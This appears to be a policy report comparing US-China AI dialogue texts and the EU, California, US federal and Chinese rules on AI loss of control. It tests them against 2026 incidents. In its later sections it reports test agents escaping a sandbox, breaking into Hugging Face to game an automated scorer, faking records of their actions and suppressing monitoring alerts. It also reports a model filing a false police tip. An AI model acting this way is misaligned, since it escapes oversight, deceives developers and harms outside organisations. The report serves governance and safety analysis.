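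In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), ministry spokesperson He Yadong says the dialogue was the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled and urge both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials this time. In August 2024, the two governments also planned a second round, according to a Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

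Holding the talks in a trade forum could affect what the officials discuss. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side of the earlier talks and treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see those talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. In 2026 the Treasury leads for the United States, and AI is on the same agenda as tariffs and investment. Trade officials can set up a phone line, but they would need specialists' help to agree on when a model has evaded its developer's control.

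The ministry did not describe what the two sides said about AI in New York, so it is unclear whether they discussed loss of control, as the Center for American Progress had urged.

### The two September texts compared

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released a fact sheet on the results late on the last day, and the Chinese State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own version on 26 September. Each government wrote three short sentences on the dialogue and the incident channel, which ChinaTechNews quotes in English:

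| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

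The sentences match closely enough to suggest that officials agreed on a common text and then changed the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not say this in its account. In November the state news agency Xinhua also used "artificial intelligence" when reporting a speech in which Bessent had said "superintelligence", as Shi and Liu (2026) show in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

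The two names probably cover the same systems, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If the term had its usual meaning of AI that surpasses people, the United States would be offering to discuss only future systems, while China was offering to discuss all AI. The new usage makes American documents harder to read, because the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses a similar term, "artificial superintelligence", for a possible future technology.

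The difference between "by" and "in" is small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

The phrase "risks and benefits" is the larger problem because it could cover loss of control, but also job losses, biased hiring software or the theft of trade secrets. Neither version of the three sentences mentions loss of control, misalignment or human oversight, so both rate as "absent". The new bilateral wording is therefore less explicit about this risk than the Bletchley Declaration, which the US and China both endorsed three years earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that either government changed its mind, since such a short announcement leaves out most topics.

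### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is more relevant to loss of control than the dialogue, because one government might use it to warn the other about an escaped AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notifications the two sides would exchange.

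American officials have described the channel in three ways. Their proposal in New York covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. The September fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" without qualification. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described a way for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

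The choice between these versions would determine whether some incidents are covered. All three would cover an American company's agent entering a Chinese power company's network to look for more computing capacity. But suppose that a Chinese model hid its abilities from its testers and never left the laboratory. That might be an "SI incident", but it would be hard to call it a threat to American national security. The New York version would therefore probably exclude it, although a government worried about misalignment would want to hear about such an early sign.

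Bessent's version raises a different problem, because Beijing may know nothing about an incident involving a Chinese model. A criminal in a third country, for example, could download one freely and use it to attack an American hospital. The phrase also covers both misuse and loss of control, which could be an advantage in a warning system. In the first hours of an attack, investigators may not know whether a person directed the software, and a government that had to establish this before calling would call too late.

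Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that a government could misread a technical event as an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his argument that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. It adds that public documents do not specify who would staff the alert channel or what either side should do after an alert.

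A runaway AI agent is the clearest case of what LaRoche describes. If an American agent damaged Chinese computers, Beijing could reasonably suspect an American operation. Washington could most usefully tell Beijing that a company had lost control of the agent and was trying to stop it. But that would mean admitting a serious failure to a rival, and Beijing might not believe it. A shared definition of loss of control would help because the two governments could agree in advance on what evidence should accompany the message, such as records of the agent's instructions.

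At the summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a military system caused the damage, officials might have to choose between the AI safety channel and the military one, and the published sentences on AI incidents don't specify which to use.

### Human control and global governance

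Standing beside Trump on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". Roytburg thinks this echoed speakers at the UN Security Council the day before, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The wording is similar, but the idea had been in China's official texts since the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so China did not need to borrow it.

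Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, used almost the same sentence on 23 October in a meeting with two American visitors, the Asia Society's John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang also called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

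Repetition shows that the phrase is official policy but doesn't clarify its meaning. In the English versions of Xi's September remark and Wang's, the "development" of AI is what must stay under control. A company could meet that standard by having people decide which models to build, even if nobody could correct the models afterwards. Xi's July speech was more explicit because it named loss of control as something to prevent. The only danger named in the passage ChinaTechNews quotes from Xi's meeting with Trump is "misuse or malicious use". Xi therefore used weaker language with Trump than at a conference in Shanghai, perhaps because officials had agreed to keep the meeting's language general.

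The September and October phrases therefore rate only as "implied". They are still useful evidence because Chinese leaders kept returning to human control when they could have spoken only about trade and access to chips. Roytburg's more cynical explanation, which could also be true, is that this language lets Beijing appear responsible while Trump publicly rejects new rules.

American officials used the word "control" to describe a different danger, that international institutions would control AI and the companies that build it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the Washington summit that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump had made the same objection to the UN General Assembly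 on 22 September.

The Chinese and American positions are therefore less directly opposed than they appear. Wang and Kratsios disagree about who should write the rules, but Kratsios did not argue that AI will always obey its operators, and Wang did not say that only a world body could keep it under control. A government could require every developer to keep a working off switch and still refuse to let the UN write that rule. The disagreement is still serious, because a warning system between two countries would do little if a company in a third country lost control of a model.

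Trump also claimed on 24 September that China shared the American wish to leave the technology "exactly where it is". That is hard to accept, because a month later China's foreign minister, Wang, called for globally applicable rules. China may still have opposed some particular restrictions.

Bessent came closer to the Chinese wording in the November speech. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the United States expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This also rates as "implied" because it describes a remedy that could apply to a careless operator as well as to an AI that resists instructions.

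China's public summary of the dialogue did not list either of these areas, EconoTimes reports, so they may be American goals rather than joint ones. To follow through on the offer to discuss testing, the US government would have to decide how much to tell Chinese officials about a testing framework it had not shown the American public.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that involve SI, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a second version of the agreement from the same interview, in which neither side would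 launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional operations, but it may be weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer spends five seconds approving an AI's list of 200 targets. Bessent also moved between "any military decisions" and "major" actions without explaining which operations are major, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack on a port would qualify.

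Both understandings limit which decisions a commander may hand to a machine, on the assumption that the machine will do what people have authorised and nothing more. Loss of control is dangerous because this assumption fails. An AI that gave a general false information to win approval for a strike would not violate either understanding, because a person would still have made the decision. The understandings also would not cover an AI that copied itself out of a civilian laboratory.

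The rule could still help with passive loss of control, because a firm ban on autonomous military action would slow the armed forces in handing decisions to AI. But Bessent described no such danger. The rest of the interview was about competition, including a claim that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The understanding rates as "absent" because it is a limit on weapons decisions.

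It is also uncertain what China accepted. Reuters cites Bessent as its source for the agreement and quotes no Chinese official confirming it. Xi's public call in Shenzhen for human control is consistent with the agreement but far more general. Without a published Chinese version, the agreement is best treated as the US government's account of a conversation. That account is a weak basis for holding either army to the agreement, especially because it contains two different thresholds.

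| Text or statement in 2026 | Level of wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and testing provisions of Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Absent | Instructions to federal agencies; voluntary for companies |
| White House summary of the new national security memorandum, June | Implied | Summary of instructions to federal agencies |
| Xi's remarks at the White House, 24 September | Implied | Political statement |
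| US and Chinese sentences on the dialogue and incident channel, 25 and 26 September | Absent | Political statements |
| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November | Implied | Political statement |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it on 20 November | Absent | Political statement, on the American account |

It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the two governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither September text rules this out. But a conversation between presidents about military operations would not replace a meeting where specialists compared ways of testing models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the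 G20 summit in Miami.

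## The texts now in force, tested on real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The break-in makes it possible to check the official wording against a real event. These are the main texts in force in December 2026:

| Text | Level of wording | Legal force | Mentions misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
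| EU Code of Practice | Defined | Guidance on how to meet binding duties | Yes, as a cause |
| California's SB 53 | Named | Enforceable duties | Not by name; covers deceiving the developer |
| US federal: AI Action Plan, Executive Order 14409 | Implied; absent | Guidance and instructions to agencies | No |
| China's Framework 2.0, updated as 3.0 | Named | Guidance | Only through "value alignment" |
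| US-China incident channel | Absent | Political statement | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. The fullest accounts of the break-in are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three took no payment from OpenAI, but spent only six days at the company, which could redact non-public information. They studied how the agents behaved and did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

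OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, so many may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way onto the internet and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

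OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks they could not solve. In their written reasoning, agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but they went ahead. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

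Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Activity had already fallen on 12 July, partly because many of the test runs had ended. Other agents kept going inside OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs in response to a security alert. The next day it linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it later quarantined the research model behind most of the activity.

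### How each text applies to the break-in

In the next table, "text" marks an answer that follows directly from the wording. "Reading" marks an interpretation that a lawyer could dispute.

| Text | Is it loss of control? | Must anyone report it, and to whom? | Must one state tell another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes (reading) | Probably the developer, to the AI Office (reading) | No (text) |
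| SB 53 | Probably, but the term is undefined (reading) | Not as loss of control (text); perhaps as deception, to the Office of Emergency Services (reading) | No (text) |
| US federal texts | No answer (text) | No (text) | No (text) |
| China's framework | In part (reading) | No (text) | No (text) |
| US-China channel | No answer (text) | No duty on companies (text) | No stated duty (text) |

#### The EU

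The Code's definition depends on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing. But for eleven days nobody was directing them, and the ability to shut them down was of little use while OpenAI did not know it needed to. OpenAI's explanation also matches the Code's list of causes. The company identified four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

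The main doubt is whether the incidents are large enough, because the Code concerns risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A break-in at a platform that many developers rely on is more likely to qualify than one company's wiped database. The break-in would still fall outside the 2026 international definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

The duty to report depends less on the label. OpenAI signed the Code, which requires a company to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI says it learned this on 20 July, which would put the deadline at 25 July.

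But the starting date is debatable. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what these observations meant. If "learning" requires someone senior to understand the evidence, a company could have it for weeks before the starting date.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act itself but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is the Act's exemption for models still in research. Most of the attack was carried out by an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a research prototype, also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. If only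 the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better case for not reporting.

#### California

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the break-in physically hurt anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

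That goes too far, because the exclusion in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) appears only in the item on models that deceive their developer, and it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception.

The deception item arguably applies. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though they were small and easy to notice. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the law refers to deception "against the frontier developer", and the scoring program belonged to the developer.

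The harder condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one way such a catastrophe could occur. A court would have to decide whether faked test records show that such a catastrophe has become more likely.

A later discovery might fit the item better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to what the law describes as subverting "controls or monitoring", provided the agents used deception.

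The duty to manage risk is broader than the duty to report. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, including the parts on internal use, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI promised isolation or monitoring in its framework and did not provide it, the company could have broken the law without having a reportable incident.

California's annual review may not close the reporting gap. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the requirement does not cover the definition of an incident. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it is still strong but the work is not done.

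#### Washington and Beijing

The federal texts do not require anyone to report the break-in. The voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 did not exist in July, and it would probably not have covered this case anyway, because it gives the government access to a model before release and OpenAI did not plan to release this one. The order's provision on crime also fits the case poorly, since nobody told the agents to attack.

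KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion. Chaudhry said Americans would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage, which could lead to an indictment or sanctions.

The agents took over other organisations' accounts and computers, so the break-in matches one part of the scenario in China's framework, in which an AI acquires outside resources. But they were trying to pass a test, and the investigators' main findings contain no sign that they sought power over people. An American company would have no reason to consult the framework. A Chinese developer in the same position would find advice on emergency controls in it, but the framework would not require the developer to report the incident.

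#### Telling another government

None of these texts would have required the United States to tell China or the EU about the incidents. California's law lets the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the federal government, among others, but does not mention foreign governments. Under the EU Code, companies send their reports to the AI Office.

The US-China channel did not exist in July. If the same break-in happened now, the channel's published wording would allow a warning but not require one. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the channel as being for serious incidents involving a country's own models, which would cover an American warning about OpenAI's agents. Under the narrower version that American officials proposed in New York, someone would first have to decide that the break-in threatened national security.

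The case for a warning would be much stronger if agents entered a foreign government's systems, and California alleges that they did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the targets of OpenAI's agents. A government that found an American company's software in its health records would want to know quickly whether a person had sent it.

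### A false tip in Philadelphia

A much smaller case shows where the thresholds are. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

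Read literally, the first part of the EU definition covers this case, because Anthropic had not reliably directed the model. But one tip in a spam folder has almost no effect on the EU market, so the sensible reading is that it is not a systemic risk and that Anthropic did not have to file an incident report with the AI Office.

California's SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report this incident as a loss of control because nobody was injured. If officers had believed the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had 15 days to report it, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. This assumes that the model was large enough for the law to cover. A threshold based on injury is easy to apply, but whether an incident meets it depends partly on luck, and it gives the state no information about failures that other people happen to catch.

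The US federal texts and China's framework have no reporting threshold for either case. A false tip to a city police force would not be a national security threat, so the New York version of the US-China channel would not cover it. The September fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents", which could include such a tip, but a channel that carried every error of this size would soon be useless.

The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which is not in force, would classify both the tip and the break-in as loss of control, because each time a model acted outside its intended scope. The EU's approach distinguishes them better, though it leaves more to judgement.

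### A stolen model

Suppose criminals steal a leading American model and order it to lock a hospital's records until the hospital pays a ransom. The model does exactly what they ask. This is misuse, so a good definition of loss of control should exclude it.

Under the international definition, this is clearly not loss of control, because the system must be outside *anyone's* control, and the thieves control this one. The EU definition is less clear because it refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The thieves can direct the model and switch it off, but the developer can no longer shut down the stolen copy. The rest of the Code suggests that this is misuse, since the listed causes concern the model's own behaviour and cyberattacks are a separate risk, but the definition alone does not settle the question.

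SB 53 has a similar problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading" control, which excludes a stolen model. But the item on "loss of control" has no definition, and a lawyer could argue that a developer whose model is stolen has lost control of it. This should matter little in practice, because the theft of a model's weights is a separate reportable incident if it leads to death or injury.

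In China's framework, the entry on an AI breaking away from human control would not cover the hospital attack, although the word *shikong* on its own might.

The US federal texts cover the stolen model far better than the break-in. Executive Order 14409 calls for protecting American technology from theft and for prosecuting people who use AI to attack computers. Bessent's version of the US-China channel would also cover the attack, because its scope depends on whose model is involved, not on who gave the orders.

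### What officials did about the break-in

The strongest American response came from the states. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about what they called its "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that the state had subpoenaed the company. By then OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

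California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither claim depends on a definition of loss of control. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Boone and to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

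The complaint still uses the term repeatedly. It alleges that OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". This use is much broader than the one in SB 53's reporting duty. Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. These positions are compatible, because people can be to blame for losing control of a system that nobody told to attack.

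OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and prefers to speak of misalignment. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company takes misalignment seriously and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its published account OpenAI credits its own security alert. The difference could matter wherever a reporting deadline starts when an incident is discovered.

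Federal officials were less visible. KQED reports that OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. Insurance Journal, citing Reuters, reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack. Neither report describes a federal finding that the company had lost control of its agents.

The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-in and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a review of recent AI capabilities and incidents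 to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. Virkkunen's statement is close to the Chinese formula on human control, but the Office also sent companies questions they had to answer.

The evidence from Beijing is only indirect. Xi called for measures against loss of control in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and TC260 added an appendix on agents to its framework in September. Either could have been a response, but TC260 had warned about AI escaping human control since 2024, so the timing is weak evidence. The United States proposed its incident alert system to China two months after the break-in. The sentences the two governments later published about the channel do not mention the break-in or any other incident.

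## Is loss of control the most promising shared ground?

People who want rival governments to cooperate on AI safety often suggest starting with loss of control. Their case depends on five premises:

1. Both the United States and China recognise the risk.
2. Neither would gain from an AI system that nobody controls.
3. The two can work on the problem without giving away military or commercial advantages.
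4. A common definition could lead to something states can do, such as reporting incidents or agreeing on red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do.
5. No other topic does better.

The first four premises would make loss of control a sensible subject for talks. Only the fifth would make it the best one.

### Recognition in Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on wording about loss of control once, when both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Since then, China has named the risk in all three versions of TC260's framework and in Xi's July 2026 speech, but the US federal texts now in force do not name it.

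Both governments had an opportunity to address the risk at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France, which held the presidency, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, an invited speaker, listed loss of control as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and concentration of power. Two other invited speakers were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who named misuse and loss of control, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe.

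The American and Chinese representatives talked mostly about other things. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned against a drift toward global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and emergency responses to AI's "inherent and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险), according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Those are two of the three risk categories in TC260's Framework 2.0, which lists an AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, so someone who knew the framework could take Fu to include it. But the dangers he named were misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminals, and arms races and misjudgement in military AI.

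Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's call the next day to leave AI as it was.

Supporters can reply that governments sometimes act on a risk before they acknowledge it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed an incident alert system to China that same week. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that the administration reviews models before release, nominally on a voluntary basis, despite its scepticism about AI safety. However, the American benchmarks measure hacking ability, and the proposed alerts concerned threats to national security. These steps show that the administration is worried about powerful models, but they don't show that it is worried about losing control of them.

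Sceptics also doubt that China shares the concern, because TC260's guidance is not binding on developers, and the registration tests that are binding focus on content. In the United States, the clearest official recognition of the risk comes from California, whose law names loss of control and imposes enforceable duties on the largest developers. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California cannot negotiate one with Beijing.

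The first premise is therefore only partly true.

### Who gains from an AI that nobody controls?

The second premise looks almost true by definition, since a state cannot direct an AI that is outside anyone's control. This distinguishes loss of control from most forms of misuse. A government may fear AI-enabled hacking and still want the best hacking tools for itself, but it has no use for an agent that does not follow orders.

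The 2026 incidents also make it harder for either country to treat loss of control as the other's problem. The German Marshall Fund reports that models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the intended scope of safety tests, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had. Third countries were affected too. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

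But countries choose how fast to develop AI and how much risk to accept, not whether to lose control of it. Suppose a cautious country has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that hurts both rivals, and a hasty one has a 2% chance. Haste puts a country ahead if its rival is cautious, and stops it falling behind if its rival is hasty. Each country will then choose haste if it values that advantage more than avoiding an extra percentage point of risk. If both do, neither gets ahead and the total risk rises from about 2% to about 4%, which leaves both worse off than if they had both been cautious.

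Trump seems to value the advantage highly, since he wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bengio told the UN Security Council that this kind of race is "not a law of nature" but the product of companies' choices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Altman said that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again. That is encouraging, but a company that slows down can usually see from its competitors' products roughly how far ahead they are, while a government may be unable to tell what a rival's laboratories are doing. A shared interest in avoiding disaster is therefore not enough unless each side can check that the other is being careful.

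The two countries' interests also diverge when the damage is limited. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese port for a week, China would suffer most of the harm. The United States would still have a reason to help, because Beijing might mistake the shutdown for an American attack. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the two countries' interests match best for strict loss of control, where everyone loses permanently, and less well for bounded events, which are easier to imagine happening soon.

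Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to lose control of AI. This gives them less shared ground than it first seems to, because each may still want to take the risks that lead to that outcome.

### What rivals could share without helping each other

Whether rivals can cooperate safely depends on what they work on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of safety work and looked for four dangers in each. Joint work could:

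- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide;
- help the rival more than oneself;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid; or
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluation, but did not advise against cooperating on the latter two.

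| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and data centre security; a backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little to leak, but states may steer standards towards their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The same computers could train dangerous models; a partner could tamper with them |
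| Evaluation | Joint tests of what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities could improve the rival's models; tests may reveal security secrets |

Verification does relatively well because it can be limited to confirming a claim that both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be found. Chinese and Western scientists also singled out verification research at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of talks.

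Loss of control spans more than one of these four areas. Agreeing on when people have lost control of a model is a matter of protocol and reveals very little. Testing whether a model could escape is an evaluation, and a realistic test would have to measure how well the model can hack. The United States classifies its benchmarks for hacking ability, so a joint programme on loss of control could run into the same secrecy as one on cyberattacks.

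Evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model may avoid part of this problem. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the model directly. For example, laboratories in both countries could insert the same simulated sabotage into agents' activity logs and compare how often their monitoring software detected it, without showing each other their models.

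A deeper objection is that methods for keeping an AI under control often also make it more useful. One common training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It makes models safer and improves their performance. An army that could monitor its AI agents reliably would probably use more of them. A country that shared such methods might reduce the risk of an accident while helping its rival deploy AI faster.

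In the early 1960s the United States accepted a similar trade-off when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing methods for controlling AI may reveal more, because the best way to control a model could depend on how its developer trained it.

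The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions drew up in 2025, draws a more optimistic comparison with aviation, where manufacturers compete for sales but cooperate on safety. Academic collaboration gives some basis for this optimism. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written papers with Chinese colleagues more often than with those from any other foreign country, though they write most of their safety papers without foreign colleagues.

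The study by Bucknall and colleagues relies on careful argument rather than experiment, and it deliberately does not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. It dates from April 2025, before AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Records of how those agents escaped would help research on control, but attackers could also learn from them what worked. The third premise holds for definitions, reporting formats and some verification, but not for much of the testing that would show whether a model is dangerous.

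### Chip controls, slowdowns and open models

Even harmless technical work may look suspicious to a rival. American sceptics can point out that Xi wanted more than safety from the September summit. Roytburg lists looser chip export controls among Xi's top requests. If Beijing treats AI safety as a favour to Washington, it may expect chips in return, even though the officials who met in New York kept export controls out of their discussion.

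Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion, that safety and security are excuses for keeping technology from others. At the Security Council, Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to choose sides. In another Council debate on 24 November, Fu warned against "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). State media are blunter, and *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) cites an expert in its headline section who accuses the United States of weaponising AI against other countries.

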